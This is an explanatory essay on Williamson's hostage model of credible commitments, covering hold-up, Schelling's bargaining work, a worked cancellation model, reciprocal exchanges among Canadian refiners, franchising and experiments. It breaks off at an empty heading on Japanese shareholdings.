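# Williamson's hostage model: making promises credible by placing assets at risk

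## What problem was Williamson trying to solve?

The hostage model, from the economics of contracts, explains how one party can get another to believe its promise by placing something valuable at risk. A hostage in this sense is an asset that its giver loses by breaking the promise and keeps by honouring it. Kings once sent their children to a rival's court on roughly those terms, and the economist Oliver Williamson argued that firms do something similar with commercial assets. He set out the idea in *Credible Commitments* (1983), an article in the *American Economic Review*, and expanded it into two chapters of *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), one on one-way trade and the other on two-way trade.

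Williamson's problem starts with equipment built for one customer. Suppose a car maker asks a small engineering firm to build a press line that can stamp only the doors of one model. The line costs $10 million, wears out in a year, and would sell for $2 million to anyone else on the day it is finished. Steel and wages will cost another $5 million. The car maker promises $16 million for the year's doors, which leaves the engineering firm a profit of $1 million.

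Once the line is installed, the car maker announces that sales are poor and that it can pay only $8 million. If the engineering firm refuses, it sells the line for $2 million. If it agrees, it collects $8 million, spends $5 million and keeps $3 million. So it agrees, and loses $7 million overall on a job it expected to be profitable. It would have accepted any offer above $7 million. Economists call this hold-up, and the press line a specific asset, meaning an investment worth much less outside the relationship it was made for. The firm has $8 million at risk, the difference between the line's cost and its resale value.

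A written contract gives the two firms limited protection. They can fix a price, but they also have to settle what happens if steel doubles in cost, or if the doors fail a safety test that doesn't exist yet. People intend to act rationally but have limited foresight and attention, which the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality. Their contracts are therefore incomplete. These gaps leave room for opportunism, which Williamson defines as "self-interest seeking with guile". For example, the car maker could claim that its sales are poor when they are healthy. The engineering firm has no good way to find out, and an outside judge may not either.

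Williamson's problem arises only when bounded rationality, opportunism and specific assets occur together. If any one of them were missing, the promise would be good enough. With perfect foresight, the firms could write a contract covering every contingency and have a court enforce it, even if the car maker were dishonest. With an honest car maker, gaps in the contract would do no harm, because both sides could sign a single clause pledging to disclose what they know and to do whatever maximises their joint profit. And if other manufacturers could use the press line, the engineering firm could find a better customer. Williamson assumes only that some people cheat and that telling them apart from honest people costs money.

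This also hurts the customer, so it has a reason to offer a hostage. A supplier that expects hold-up will ask for a higher price or build with general-purpose machinery that does the job less well. Williamson gives the example of a remote mining town. If the company asks miners to build their own houses there, they are making a specific investment, since a house forty miles from the nearest city is worth little to someone the mine has just laid off. They will hold out for higher wages or a signing bonus. The company would do better to own the houses and rent them on leases that bind the company but let the miners leave easily. Mobile homes later removed much of the difficulty because they could be moved elsewhere.

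Williamson admits that real company towns seldom worked out so sensibly. Workers believed vague assurances and bargained hard only after they had moved. His theory assumes hard-headed parties who price the risk in advance. He thinks this assumption causes fewer problems when the parties are firms.

### Between the market and the firm

The hostage idea belongs to transaction cost economics, the study of how the costs of planning, adapting and safeguarding exchange shape contracts and organisations. The field's founding question comes from Ronald Coase, who in 1937 treated firms and markets as two ways of coordinating work and asked why some work is organised within firms rather than through markets. He answered that using a market has its own costs, and that a firm takes over where it can organise the work at lower cost.

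For decades, economists could explain any arrangement after the fact by declaring that it must have had the lower transaction costs, because nobody had said which features of a transaction make the market expensive. Williamson tried to fix this by matching governance (the arrangements under which the parties carry out a deal and settle their disputes) to the transaction. An ordinary market contract is enough when assets are general-purpose, but the parties need more protection when assets are specific to the deal. Researchers can test this without measuring transaction costs directly, by checking whether more elaborate arrangements appear where assets are more specific.

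The most obvious protection is common ownership. If the car maker buys the engineering firm, it no longer has a separate supplier to squeeze. But the press shop may lose the economies of scale that came from serving several customers, and an owner who used to keep the profits becomes a salaried manager. Williamson argues that a promise to intervene in the new division only when that helps would be weak, because the parent sets the internal prices and controls the accounts, so it can take back whatever rewards it said the division would keep. Buying the supplier therefore replaces one credibility problem with another. General Motors seems to have recognized this in 1984, when it bought 11 percent of a technology company called Teknowledge and explained that buying all of it would kill the goose that laid the golden egg.

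Hostages are a middle course between merging and relying on an unprotected promise. The two firms stay separate and keep their incentives, while the firm making the promise gives the other some protection against a breach. Williamson puts several devices in this middle ground, including penalties for ending a contract early, private arbitration and reciprocal trade.

Williamson also objected to antitrust policy. In the postwar decades, American economists and officials tended to suspect monopoly when they saw an unusual contract term. Donald Turner, whom Williamson quotes as representative, said he approached restrictions on customers and territories "inhospitably in the tradition of antitrust". If some of those terms were safeguards for specific investments, the authorities were attacking arrangements that made trade cheaper. Williamson thought they had done so repeatedly. He presumed that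 such terms serve efficiency until someone shows otherwise, though each case still has to be examined.

### Why not leave it to the courts?

None of this would matter much if courts enforced promises cheaply and well. Williamson calls the belief that they do "legal centralism", and he thinks lawyers and economists had mostly taken it for granted because it was convenient. The belief goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that words are too weak to bind people to their covenants, so some coercive power must compel them. Williamson agrees that words are too weak but disagrees that the state has to do the compelling. Under private ordering, the parties build the means of governing their dealings into the relationship.

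Williamson's best example is a thirty-two-year coal contract between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company. The parties acknowledged in it that the contract would prove to have omissions and defects, and that these might cause hardship to either side. A gap of more than ten percent between the adjusted base price and the market price counts as a hardship. The injured party files a claim with supporting data, the two have sixty days to agree on a remedy, and if they can't, the matter goes to arbitration. The parties probably would not have included these provisions if they had expected a court to resolve disputes quickly and accurately.

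Williamson also draws on the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay, who found in the 1960s that businesspeople settled most of their disputes informally. They talked of cancelling an order where a lawyer would have talked of breaching a contract. This evidence against legal centralism is weaker than it looks, because few disputes may reach court precisely when both sides can predict the ruling and settle on that basis. A stronger argument is that the parties can often devise a remedy that suits them better than a judge's, since a judge is an outsider who applies general rules with limited knowledge of the facts.

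Williamson accepts that private bargains take place in "the shadow of the law", a phrase he takes from Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser, and he calls pure private ordering a fiction. But he thinks this fiction is at least as instructive as the opposite one, and more instructive when the subject is transaction costs.

Other economists had already asked how an agreement might enforce itself without a court. In Lester Telser's version, the only punishment for cheating is that the other side stops trading. That works as long as future trade is worth more than the gain from cheating today, but it fails if everyone knows when the trading will end. Each side then expects the other to cheat in the last round, because there is no future trade to lose. This gives them no reason to be honest in the round before, and the same logic applies to every earlier round. Williamson notes that the transactions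 he studies can be finite and usually are. A hostage can deter cheating in these transactions because its giver still has something to lose in the final round.

### The debt to Schelling

The idea appeared earlier in the theory of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) studied the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other, setting aside the search for mutually profitable deals. He argued that, paradoxically, a bargainer may gain power by giving up freedom. For example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 might make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. Buying at any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he truly won't do it, and the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. In a short 1993 memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*,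 Schelling recalled that he hit on the idea in graduate school and then saw it used all the time during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

Schelling discusses promises in a short section near the end of the theoretical part of his 1956 essay. He observes that corporations have a "right" to be sued, and although nobody enjoys a lawsuit, nobody would lend to them without that right. A kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner faces the same difficulty. Both men want the prisoner to be able to promise silence, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. Schelling adds that bargainers may therefore have to arrange incentives as well as divide gains. He mentions rival firms that exchange shares, with a footnote that reads, in full, "In an earlier age, hostages were exchanged."

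The two kinds of self-binding differ in who can undo them. The house buyer's bet is useless if the seller can get him out of it, say by paying the third party to cancel it. A promise is made to the other party, who can release the promiser at any time.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, reprinted the essay as its second chapter and discussed hostages further in the fifth. An enforceable promise, he says, needs an authority able to punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due. Disarmament agreements tend to lack both. He suggests that the United States could reassure the Soviet Union against surprise attack by sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, each class arriving before the last one left. He also sees a weakness in any use of hostages, which is that the holder has to guess how much the giver cares about them. A king who sends his daughter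 to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he doesn't secretly dislike her.

By the tenth chapter the hostages are whole populations. If each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other's cities even after being attacked, each holds the other's civilians hostage without moving them. The arrangement is stable only while neither side can wipe out the other's retaliatory weapons in a first strike. This leads Schelling to conclusions he knew would sound perverse. Even the enemy's missiles are reassuring when they are hidden in submarines, because a country that doesn't fear losing its weapons has less reason to fire them first. By the same logic, defending one's own cities takes hostages back, which makes the arrangement less stable. Schelling (1960) put the comparison more cautiously in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, calling such a standoff "in some ways equivalent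 to an exchange of hostages".

### Commitments and threats

Williamson took the idea of the hostage from Schelling and applied it to trade instead of rivalry. He also used the word "commitment" more narrowly, which can confuse anyone who reads both. For Schelling, a commitment is any binding of oneself, whether it backs a threat or a promise. Williamson uses "credible commitment" for what parties do to support an alliance or an exchange, such as a customer giving its supplier a hostage. He uses "credible threat" for a unilateral move to gain an advantage over a rival, such as a company investing in specialised plant to keep newcomers out of its market. Both usually involve a specialised investment that is hard to reverse. Williamson expected commitments to make trade more efficient and pre-emptive investments to be commonly antisocial.

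Williamson then calls commitments "arguably the more fundamental" subject, though economists had written far more about threats. He blames the neglect on legal centralism, since anyone who assumes that courts enforce promises has no reason to study other ways of making them believable. That is a decent explanation of the neglect, but it doesn't show that commitments are more fundamental than threats, and the claim relies heavily on the word "arguably."

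Schelling gives some reason to doubt that threats and promises can be separated so cleanly. He describes a game in which one player's threat fails unless a promise comes with it, because the other player must believe that giving in will spare him. He ends by treating threat and promise as names for different aspects of one tactic. A hostage has both aspects, because the holder will keep it if the giver cheats and return it if the giver performs. Williamson's distinction sorts arrangements by purpose, which is often what one wants to know, but arrangements with different purposes may work by the same mechanism.

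A commitment's purpose is also an unreliable guide to who benefits from it. Williamson concedes in a footnote that an alliance is always formed in relation to someone outside it. Suppliers could use credible commitments to maintain an alliance against their customers, who would be worse off the better the commitments worked. Several of Schelling's examples of promises that need support are of this kind, such as competitors who agree to stay out of each other's territory and redesign their products so that they won't sell there. Williamson's own book describes a similar historical case. American manufacturers of the 1870s and 1880s, whose price-fixing agreements kept collapsing, bought stock in one another's companies. They wanted to inspect the books and catch cheats, so the shares served more for monitoring than as hostages. Because they couldn't be sure the books were honest, they moved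 on to merger. Had the shareholdings worked, they would have made the manufacturers' promises to each other more credible and raised prices for their customers.

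## How does a hostage make a promise credible, and when does it fail?

In Williamson's model, a buyer promises not to cancel an order lightly. In the first of two periods, the buyer orders one unit of a product and a supplier makes whatever investment the job needs. In the second, the buyer learns what the product is worth to it and either takes delivery or cancels. That value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 could stand for $1 million, for example.

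The supplier can choose between two technologies. The general-purpose one costs v₁ to run, and the supplier loses nothing if the buyer cancels, because it can put everything to other uses. The special-purpose one costs v₂ to run but needs an earlier investment of k, which is worthless outside this order. Williamson works in symbols, but as an illustration, let v₁ = 0.5, v₂ = 0.2 and k = 0.15. The special-purpose technology is cheaper overall, at 0.35 against 0.5, but the supplier cannot recover the 0.15 investment if the buyer cancels.

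Williamson's benchmark for trade between two separate firms is a single firm that both makes and sells the product, and so has no trading partner to cheat. Once it has paid k, this firm produces whenever the product is worth more than the running cost. The general technology gives it an expected benefit of (1 − v₁)²/2, or 0.125. The special technology gives (1 − v₂)²/2 − k, or 0.32 − 0.15 = 0.17. So the best plan is to use the special technology and produce whenever the value exceeds 0.2.

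### Three contracts

Under contract I, the buyer pays for the specific asset and lends it to whichever supplier bids lowest. The supplier has nothing at risk, so it charges only its running cost of 0.2, and the buyer gets the full 0.17. A car maker could do this with the dies that shape its doors, since it can collect them and take them to another supplier if the first one becomes difficult. It couldn't do this with a supplier's trained staff or a factory built next door.

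Under contract II, the supplier makes the investment and gets paid only if the buyer takes delivery. The buyer does so when the value exceeds the price p₂, which happens with probability 1 − p₂. To break even, the supplier has to recover k from those occasions alone:

p₂ = v₂ + k/(1 − p₂)

A higher price causes more cancellations, which require a higher price. In the example the price settles at 0.50. (A price of 0.70 also solves the equation, but competing suppliers would undercut it.) The buyer's expected benefit is 0.125, the same as with the general technology, so the buyer gains nothing from the better technology. This happens because the buyer cancels whenever the product is worth between 0.2 and 0.5, although it would cost only 0.2 to make. If k were 0.17 instead of 0.15, no price would let the supplier break even, though the integrated firm would still prefer the special technology.

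Contract III adds a hostage. The buyer pays p₃ on delivery, and if it cancels it loses something it values at h. The supplier receives the lost hostage and values it at αh, where α lies between 0 and 1. Cancelling now costs the buyer h, so it takes delivery whenever the value exceeds m = p₃ − h. The supplier breaks even at

p₃ = v₂ + (k − mαh)/(1 − m)

Suppose the hostage is a cash bond equal to the supplier's investment, so that h = k and α = 1. The price falls to v₂ + k, or 0.35, and the buyer cancels only when the value is below 0.2, as the integrated firm would. The buyer's benefit is again 0.17.

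| Arrangement | Price on delivery | Buyer cancels below | Buyer's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General technology | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Contract I (buyer also pays 0.15 for the asset) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.170 |
| Contract II (no hostage) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Contract III, h = 0.15, α = 1 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.170 |
| Contract III, h = 0.15, α = 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.131 |

If the product turns out to be worth 0.25, the buyer loses 0.10 by taking delivery at 0.35 and would lose 0.15 by cancelling, so it takes delivery. The buyer may regret the deal, but delivery is the right outcome because the product is worth more than it costs to make. One time in five, the value falls below 0.2, and the buyer cancels and pays the bond, which in this model works more like a correctly priced cancellation fee than a punishment. Cancelling is then the right outcome because the product is worth less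 than it costs to make.

The buyer gains by offering a hostage before the contract is signed, although afterward it would prefer a smaller one and wouldn't care whether the supplier valued it. Suppliers price in the risk of cancellation beforehand, and since competition leaves them only breaking even, the whole saving from a hostage goes to the buyer. A buyer that posts the bond pays more on average (0.31 against 0.25), but it also receives the product 80 percent of the time instead of 50. Williamson notes that the argument still holds if suppliers insist on a target profit instead of breaking even, although the higher prices would put off some final customers.

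### What if the supplier wants the bond?

A cash bond may tempt a real supplier to provoke a cancellation, a risk left out of the model, where the supplier is passive. Cash otherwise looks like the ideal hostage, since a dollar is worth the same to both sides. In the example, the supplier earns a margin of 0.15 over its running cost if it delivers and collects 0.15 if the buyer cancels, so it has no financial reason to prefer either outcome. If careful work costs even slightly more than careless work, the supplier will do better by provoking a cancellation.

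A supplier holding a hostage might provoke the buyer into cancelling so that it can keep the hostage, which Williamson calls contrived cancellation. The supplier might withhold information the buyer needs, or do the job badly while technically complying with the contract, and the buyer would struggle to prove either. This is one form of expropriation hazard, the risk that the holder finds a pretext to keep the hostage even though the giver honoured the promise. Kenneth Clarkson, Roger Miller and Timothy Muris had argued that courts sometimes refuse to enforce clauses that fix damages in advance because of the same danger. Other legal scholars doubted this explanation, but Williamson thought nobody had found a better one.

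The buyer may also not know how much the supplier has invested. A supplier could spend 0.05, claim to have spent 0.15, engineer a breach and keep a bond of 0.15, for a profit of 0.10. Williamson doesn't think this matters much where suppliers compete and fly-by-night firms are rare. It matters more if the supplier could use its specialised equipment to enter the buyer's own market after seizing the bond.

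Even an honest supplier can cause trouble by haggling over gaps in the contract. Some agreed adjustments may also turn out to be mistaken, so the parties have to keep renegotiating as they learn more. A bond doesn't settle what happens when the specification changes halfway through, and each side can hold out for better terms while the work is on hold. Williamson suggests arbitration by someone who knows the trade, or reciprocal exposure, where both parties hold specific assets that lose value if the relationship ends.

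A buyer that sees these risks will demand better terms before it posts a bond, which uses up some of the gain. It could also post a smaller bond, and Williamson lists this kind of partial compensation among the possible compromises. In the example, a cash bond of 0.075, half the supplier's investment, gives a price of about 0.38 and a benefit of about 0.164, compared with 0.125 with no bond and 0.17 with a full one. The supplier now earns about 0.18 over its running cost by delivering and only 0.075 if the buyer cancels, so it has a good reason to deliver. The smaller bond works well because the cancellations it fails to prevent are mostly those where the product was worth little more than it cost to make.

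The buyer can also invest in specialised assets of its own. A car maker that has fitted out an assembly line for one model will want the doors even when sales are disappointing, because the line is useless without them. Its supplier can therefore charge less without holding a hostage. But the supplier then has nothing to seize as compensation if the car maker cancels anyway, so the result falls short of the benchmark.

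### The ugly princess

A holder isn't tempted to seize a hostage he doesn't want. Williamson imagines a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage. He should send the ugly one, because losing her would hurt him just as much but his enemy has less reason to invent an excuse for keeping her. In the model, the ugly princess is a hostage with α close to 0.

Parisi (2017), in *The Language of Law and Economics*, distinguishes a hostage from collateral by its value to each party. A hostage in this strict sense is valuable to the party making the promise and worth little or nothing to the other, while both value collateral about equally. A cash bond is therefore closer to collateral, though Williamson's model covers both. Parisi's example is the golden parachute, a payment promised to an employee who loses the job. It reassures someone whose skills are useful only to one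 employer. But if the payment is too generous, the employee may try to get fired.

In *The Hostage Problem*, the economist David Friedman makes the same point with a sale of rice. A buyer agrees to take a hundred bushels in a month, and the seller worries that the buyer will back out. A deposit from the buyer would help, but it would also tempt the seller to keep the money and sell the rice to someone else. A deposit from the seller would reverse the problem. If the buyer instead leaves his eldest son with the seller as a guest until the rice is paid for, the seller gains nothing by keeping the son.

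According to the sociologist Raub (2004), a hostage can support trust in three ways: it can bind the giver, compensate the holder if the giver abuses that trust, and signal something about the giver that the holder can't observe. The ugly princess, a hostage worthless to its holder, can bind and signal but can't compensate. Williamson thinks such a hostage is good enough where a supplier only wants to tell reliable customers from bad credit risks, provided the two differ enough that only the reliable ones find posting a hostage worthwhile. It works less well where the supplier stands to lose its investment. With h = 0.15 and α = 0, the price in the example rises from 0.35 to 0.40 and the buyer's benefit falls to about 0.131, barely better than with no hostage. Nearly all of the loss comes from the quarter of cases in which the buyer cancels and forfeits something worthless to the supplier.

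A larger worthless hostage would be better here, because a hostage that nobody wants does the least harm when its giver never loses it. If the buyer stood to lose 0.35, it would never cancel, so the supplier could charge 0.35 and the buyer's benefit would be 0.15. That is still below 0.17, because the buyer would sometimes accept a product worth less than it cost to make.

### Will the holder carry out the forfeit?

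All of this assumes that the giver actually loses the hostage after a breach. In England's twelfth-century civil war, John Marshal held Newbury Castle against King Stephen. As Friedman tells the story, John promised to surrender if no relief came within three days, and gave his young son William as a hostage. He then used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to carry out the threat, and William survived.

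Friedman concludes that Stephen overestimated what the boy was worth to his father. That may be right, but John would also have had reason to say what he did if he loved his son and had judged, correctly, that Stephen was too soft-hearted to hang the boy. The source is a biography written in honour of William, so it isn't much of a guide to what John felt. Either way the hostage failed, and Stephen had little way of knowing in advance whether John didn't value the boy enough or didn't believe the threat.

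Stephen's difficulty was common. Kosto (2012), in *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, finds that medieval parties often broke the agreements that hostages guaranteed but rarely executed the hostages. This suggests that a threat to a hostage's life was weaker than it sounded. Hostages may still have been useful, since captivity was itself a hardship and some agreements may have held because of them.

A holder who gains nothing from seizing a hostage, such as the ugly princess, has no reason to seize it before a breach but also none to seize it afterwards, especially if doing so is unpleasant. A holder of cash will readily carry out the forfeit, but may do so without waiting for a breach. A low α therefore makes the holder more likely to leave a breach unpunished, while a high α makes the holder more likely to seize the hostage when there has been no breach.

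Friedman suggests that Stephen would have done better to be the sort of person who carries out a threat even when it no longer serves any purpose. A less grim solution is available when the stake is money. In *Contracts in Cyberspace*, Friedman (2000) considers an anonymous trader who has no reputation to lose. The trader can post a bond with an arbitrator, who decides whether to pay some or all of it to the other side. An arbitrator who stole bonds would soon run out of customers, and the trader can also insist on a second arbitrator to settle any dispute with the first. The arrangement relies on the arbitrator's reputation instead of the trader's, so the bond is safer when the arbitrator's future business is worth more. It also requires an asset that someone else can hold, which rules out many of the things firms and governments care about most.

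### How large should the hostage be?

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, sets out conditions under which self-interested people would choose to post a hostage and keep their word. He starts from a simple game that he and Jeroen Weesie had analysed. In one example, an employer must decide whether to pay for an employee's training, knowing that the employee may then leave for a better offer. Suppose the employee gains 40 by being trained and staying, and 100 by being trained and leaving. Without a hostage the employee will leave, so the employer doesn't offer the training, and both are worse off than if the employee had been trained and stayed. If the employee would lose a hostage worth more than the 60 gained by leaving, staying becomes the better choice and the employer can offer the training.

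In this simple game a very large hostage works as well as a small one, since nobody ever loses it. Raub finds that implausible, and his fuller model allows for bad luck. The employee may fall ill, for example, and forfeit the hostage without having cheated. If there's a 10 percent chance of this, a hostage worth more than 400 costs an honest employee more on average than the 40 that the training is worth. The hostage also has to be slightly larger than before, about 67, because staying no longer guarantees its return. Any hostage between about 67 and 400 therefore works. At a 40 percent risk of innocent loss, both limits are 100, and at any higher risk no hostage works.

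The fuller model also requires that the fees, lost flexibility and other burdens of posting the hostage be small enough for the deal to remain worthwhile. If bad luck is likely, the hostage must also compensate the employer. And it works as a signal only if posting it is less of a burden for reliable people than for unreliable ones. Buying a house near the office meets this last condition because it weakens the bargaining position of someone who expects an offer from a distant employer, and is much less of a burden for someone with no such prospects. The house is an ugly princess, because the employer gets nothing if the employee has to sell it. A contract to repay the training costs is closer to collateral.

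Raub's conditions address only part of the enforcement objection. They specify when a hostage will work if the rules for losing it are followed, and Raub takes those rules as given. He counts the risk that the holder won't return the hostage among the costs of posting it. He acknowledges that this is unsatisfactory when the holder acts strategically, and that a proper treatment would have to allow for cheating by both sides.

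A rough deterrence test, offered here only as an illustration, brings the two problems together. Let g be what the giver gains from breaking the promise, h what the hostage is worth to the giver, and q the chance that the holder detects the breach and carries out the forfeit. A giver who cares only about the average outcome will keep the promise if

q × h > g

Friedman's other example fails this test because h is too small. In the Norse myth, the wolf Fenrir lets the gods tie him up on condition that the god Tyr puts his right hand in the wolf's mouth. When the gods refuse to release him, Fenrir bites off the hand, so q is as high as it can be. But the gods wanted him bound more than they wanted Tyr to keep his hand. With King Stephen, either q or h was too low.

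The test leaves out the expropriation hazard. Let f be the chance that the giver loses the hostage despite keeping the promise, through bad luck or because the holder finds a pretext. Only the extra risk created by a breach deters the giver, so the condition becomes (q − f) × h > g. Suppose the employee who gains 60 by leaving has only a 20 percent chance of being caught and punished. Under the first version of the test, the hostage must be worth more than 300. With a 10 percent risk of losing it despite keeping the promise, it must be worth more than 600, well above the 400 at which an honest employee would refuse the deal. If the holder will keep the hostage whatever happens, q equals f, and the hostage gives the giver no reason to keep the promise.

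## Do firms and people use hostages this way, and does it help?

Whoever holds a bond may be tempted to seize it. Williamson's remedy is reciprocal exposure, in which two firms each build specialised capacity to supply the other. Both plants act as hostages because they lose much of their value if the trade ends. But neither firm would gain the other's plant, so neither has a reason to invent a breach.

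Williamson illustrates this with three possible levels of demand. A product costs 1 to make once the seller has paid for its equipment, and the contract price is 2. The product may be worth 4 to the buyer, just under 2 (say 1.99), or nothing. In one-way trade, the buyer takes delivery only when the product is worth 4. At 1.99, the buyer refuses because accepting would lose it 0.01, although the seller would have earned 1 and the two firms together would have gained 0.99.

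Suppose each firm sells to the other on these terms, and refusing a delivery ends both sales. At 1.99, each firm loses 0.01 on what it buys and earns 1 on what it sells, so both keep trading.

| Value of the product | One-way buyer's gain from accepting | One-way seller's gain | Each firm's gain in two-way trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.99 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

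The contract price no longer affects the decision, because each firm gets back as a seller what it pays as a buyer. Each firm compares the product's value with the cost of making it, as a single integrated firm would. In the earlier example, with a running cost of 0.2 and an investment of 0.15, each firm would expect the full benefit of 0.17 without anyone posting a bond.

This works only if demand rises and falls together in the two firms' markets. If sales collapse in one market alone, the firm there will want to stop while its partner wants to continue. Both firms must also have made the specialised investment. A firm that used the general-purpose technology, with a running cost of 0.5, would cancel whenever the product was worth less than 0.5, while its partner would want to keep trading until the value fell to 0.2.

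Much reciprocal trade involves no hostages. In a 1963 survey of 163 corporate executives, most said their firms favoured suppliers that were also customers only when price, quality and delivery were equal. The economist George Stigler pointed out that a member of a price-fixing ring could secretly cut its price by overpaying for something the customer sells. Williamson applies the hostage explanation only where both sides have specialised assets at risk. The US Department of Justice's 1968 merger guidelines made no such distinction and called reciprocal buying an "economically unjustified business practice".

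### Oil companies that supply their rivals

Williamson's main case is the petroleum exchange, in which two competing refiners supply each other in different regions. Under an agreement signed in 1963, Imperial supplied Shell in the Maritimes, on Canada's Atlantic coast, and received product in Montreal. Refineries are cheapest to run when they are large, so it makes sense for a company to buy from a rival that already has one nearby rather than build its own everywhere it sells petrol.

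That explains why rivals trade, but not why they swap. Williamson argues that a refiner which enlarges its plant to serve a competitor would be left with unwanted capacity if the competitor stopped buying. If the competitor has enlarged a plant of its own in return, it has as much to lose. The companies usually defended exchanges by saying they avoided hauling fuel across the country, but Williamson finds this insufficient because two separate one-way purchases would avoid just as much hauling.

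The Canadian government's competition investigators, however, concluded that the established refiners were charging an entry fee to keep others out. Their eight-volume study, *The State of Competition in the Canadian Petroleum Industry* (1981), drew on internal company documents of a kind economists rarely see. In one, Gulf wrote that the industry "will allow a participant who has paid his ante, to play the game". The ante was capital invested in refining, distribution and marketing. Companies that hadn't invested enough got no supply or got it on worse terms.

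Williamson thinks the entry fee could be a hostage. Shell's account fits this reading well. Shell had built little in the Maritimes, but it counted its refining investment in Montreal as a contribution made "by exchange" and concluded that it had "paid an entrance fee". A buyer with nothing at risk is more likely to cancel, so a supplier that charges it more may only be covering the cost of that risk. American price discrimination law did not recognize this argument. It allowed a seller to charge less only for savings tied to quantity or to match a competitor's offer, not because a buyer had posted a hostage.

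The growth limits are harder to defend. Imperial complained that Shell was expanding too quickly in the Maritimes, and renewed the agreement only with a price penalty if Shell exceeded "normal growth rates". It also generally barred Shell from buying fuel for the region from other suppliers. Gulf also wanted to supply competitors with only enough for normal growth. Williamson suggests that such terms may keep the two sides equally exposed, since a partner that grows fast enough can build its own refinery and abandon the exchange. He accepts that they may also divide up the market, and that a single term could have both effects.

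The investigators also complained that exchanges reveal rivals' plans and let large refiners dominate small ones. Williamson dismisses both complaints, it seems too quickly, because any long-term supply agreement would have the same effects. A refiner that depends on a rival for fuel in one region and supplies that rival in another has much to lose by starting a price war with it. This mutual dependence makes a promise to keep trading more credible, and it can also make an unspoken promise not to compete too hard more credible. Imperial's treatment of Shell looks at least partly like this.

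Williamson names conditions that would help distinguish the two explanations. Efficiency is more plausible if the exchange is long-term and takes up a significant share of each plant's capacity, and if an efficient plant is large compared with the amount traded. Collusion is more plausible if a few firms dominate a market that newcomers can't easily enter. Refusing good terms to an independent buyer would also point to collusion, but only if the buyer had offered a comparable commitment. These tests are sensible, but Williamson doesn't apply them to figures for the Canadian refiners. He therefore shows that an exchange could be a safeguard, but not how many of the refiners' exchanges were safeguards.

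### Franchises and a cheap supply of coke

In franchising, hostages serve a different purpose, which is to protect a shared brand. A driver who stops at a roadside restaurant judges it by the name on the sign. An owner who saves money by serving bad food keeps the savings, while every outlet in the chain loses a little business. The economist Benjamin Klein argued that the franchisor can deter this by renting the site to the owner on a short lease. An owner who loses the franchise then has to move out and forfeits whatever part of the initial investment can't be moved or sold.

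Critics said that powerful companies were imposing these terms on small businesses that had no choice. Williamson replied with a thought experiment in which the inventor of the brand sells every territory outright and leaves. The owners discover that some of them are skimping on quality and hire the inventor back to inspect outlets, collect hostages and expel offenders. They would be agreeing to much the same terms for their own benefit. This shows that franchisees could want the terms, but it doesn't show that any particular lease is fair. A company that gets a thriving site back when it ends a franchise has some reason to find fault with the franchisee, which is the expropriation hazard.

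Williamson also cites a contract that Victor Goldberg and John Erickson found in the market for coke, a fuel-like carbon product. The producer sold coke to a processor at about a quarter of the market price and also charged the processor rent for the land under its plant. Goldberg and Erickson suspected that the rent was above the market rate. If so, the processor was paying a large fixed sum whether or not it took deliveries, and the low price gave it a strong reason to take them. That arrangement would be close to what the hostage model recommends.

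### Hostages in the laboratory

Experimenters can test the mechanism more directly, because they decide what the hostage is worth and when a player loses it. In *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, Raub and Keren (1993) derived predictions from a formal model and tested them in several experiments. They asked whether people play a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by departing from their plan at any stage. They also examined maximin strategies, in which a player picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The results supported both ideas.

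A companion article, *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993), dealt with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. In theory, self-interested players should post hostages large enough to remove the gain from cheating.

In an experiment, 216 people played prisoner's dilemma games in which they could post hostages. They reliably posted hostages and cooperated only when doing so was an equilibrium and also met the maximin criterion, meaning that it protected them against the worst case. Charging for the arrangement deterred many players, but attaching a bonus to the hostage made no difference. A firm that understands Williamson's argument might still refuse to post a bond because it can't be sure the other side understands it too.

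Raub concludes from this research that people trust and cooperate much more when the holder receives something of value after a breach. This counts against using an "ugly princess", a hostage that is worthless to its holder. However, the holder cannot cheat in the models behind these experiments, so the models include the benefit of a valuable hostage but not the temptation to seize it.

Raub also mentions a less calculating explanation for why hostages work. Someone may see the offer of a hostage as a kindness and return it by trusting the giver, who may then want to act consistently with the offer. Either motive could produce cooperation even when the hostage is too small to deter anyone. An experimenter who finds that hostages increase trust must therefore vary their size to learn whether deterrence is responsible.

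*Fostering Cooperation Through the Enhancement of Own Vulnerability* (Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof, 2017) reports an experiment close to Williamson's hostage model. Players could make themselves more vulnerable, which made any punishment by the other player more effective. Some chose their level of vulnerability in a single step. Others raised it gradually and could make each increase depend on what the other player did. Players learned to cooperate only when they had one procedure or the other. Those who wanted to cooperate accepted more vulnerability under the gradual procedure, and this led to more mutual cooperation. This is good evidence that vulnerability itself matters, and it suggests that wary partners should increase theirs in small steps.

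*Pledging one's trustworthiness through gifts* (Danese and Mittone, 2022) reports a more recent experiment in which one player could send a token to another, who then decided whether to hand over money. Some players kept the same partner, while others got a new one each round. The tokens resemble the gifts that ethnographers have seen people give to win new trading partners. A gift may reveal something about the giver's character or intentions, but it can't bind the giver as a hostage does, because the giver loses it whether or not they behave well afterwards.

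### Shares as hostages in Japan

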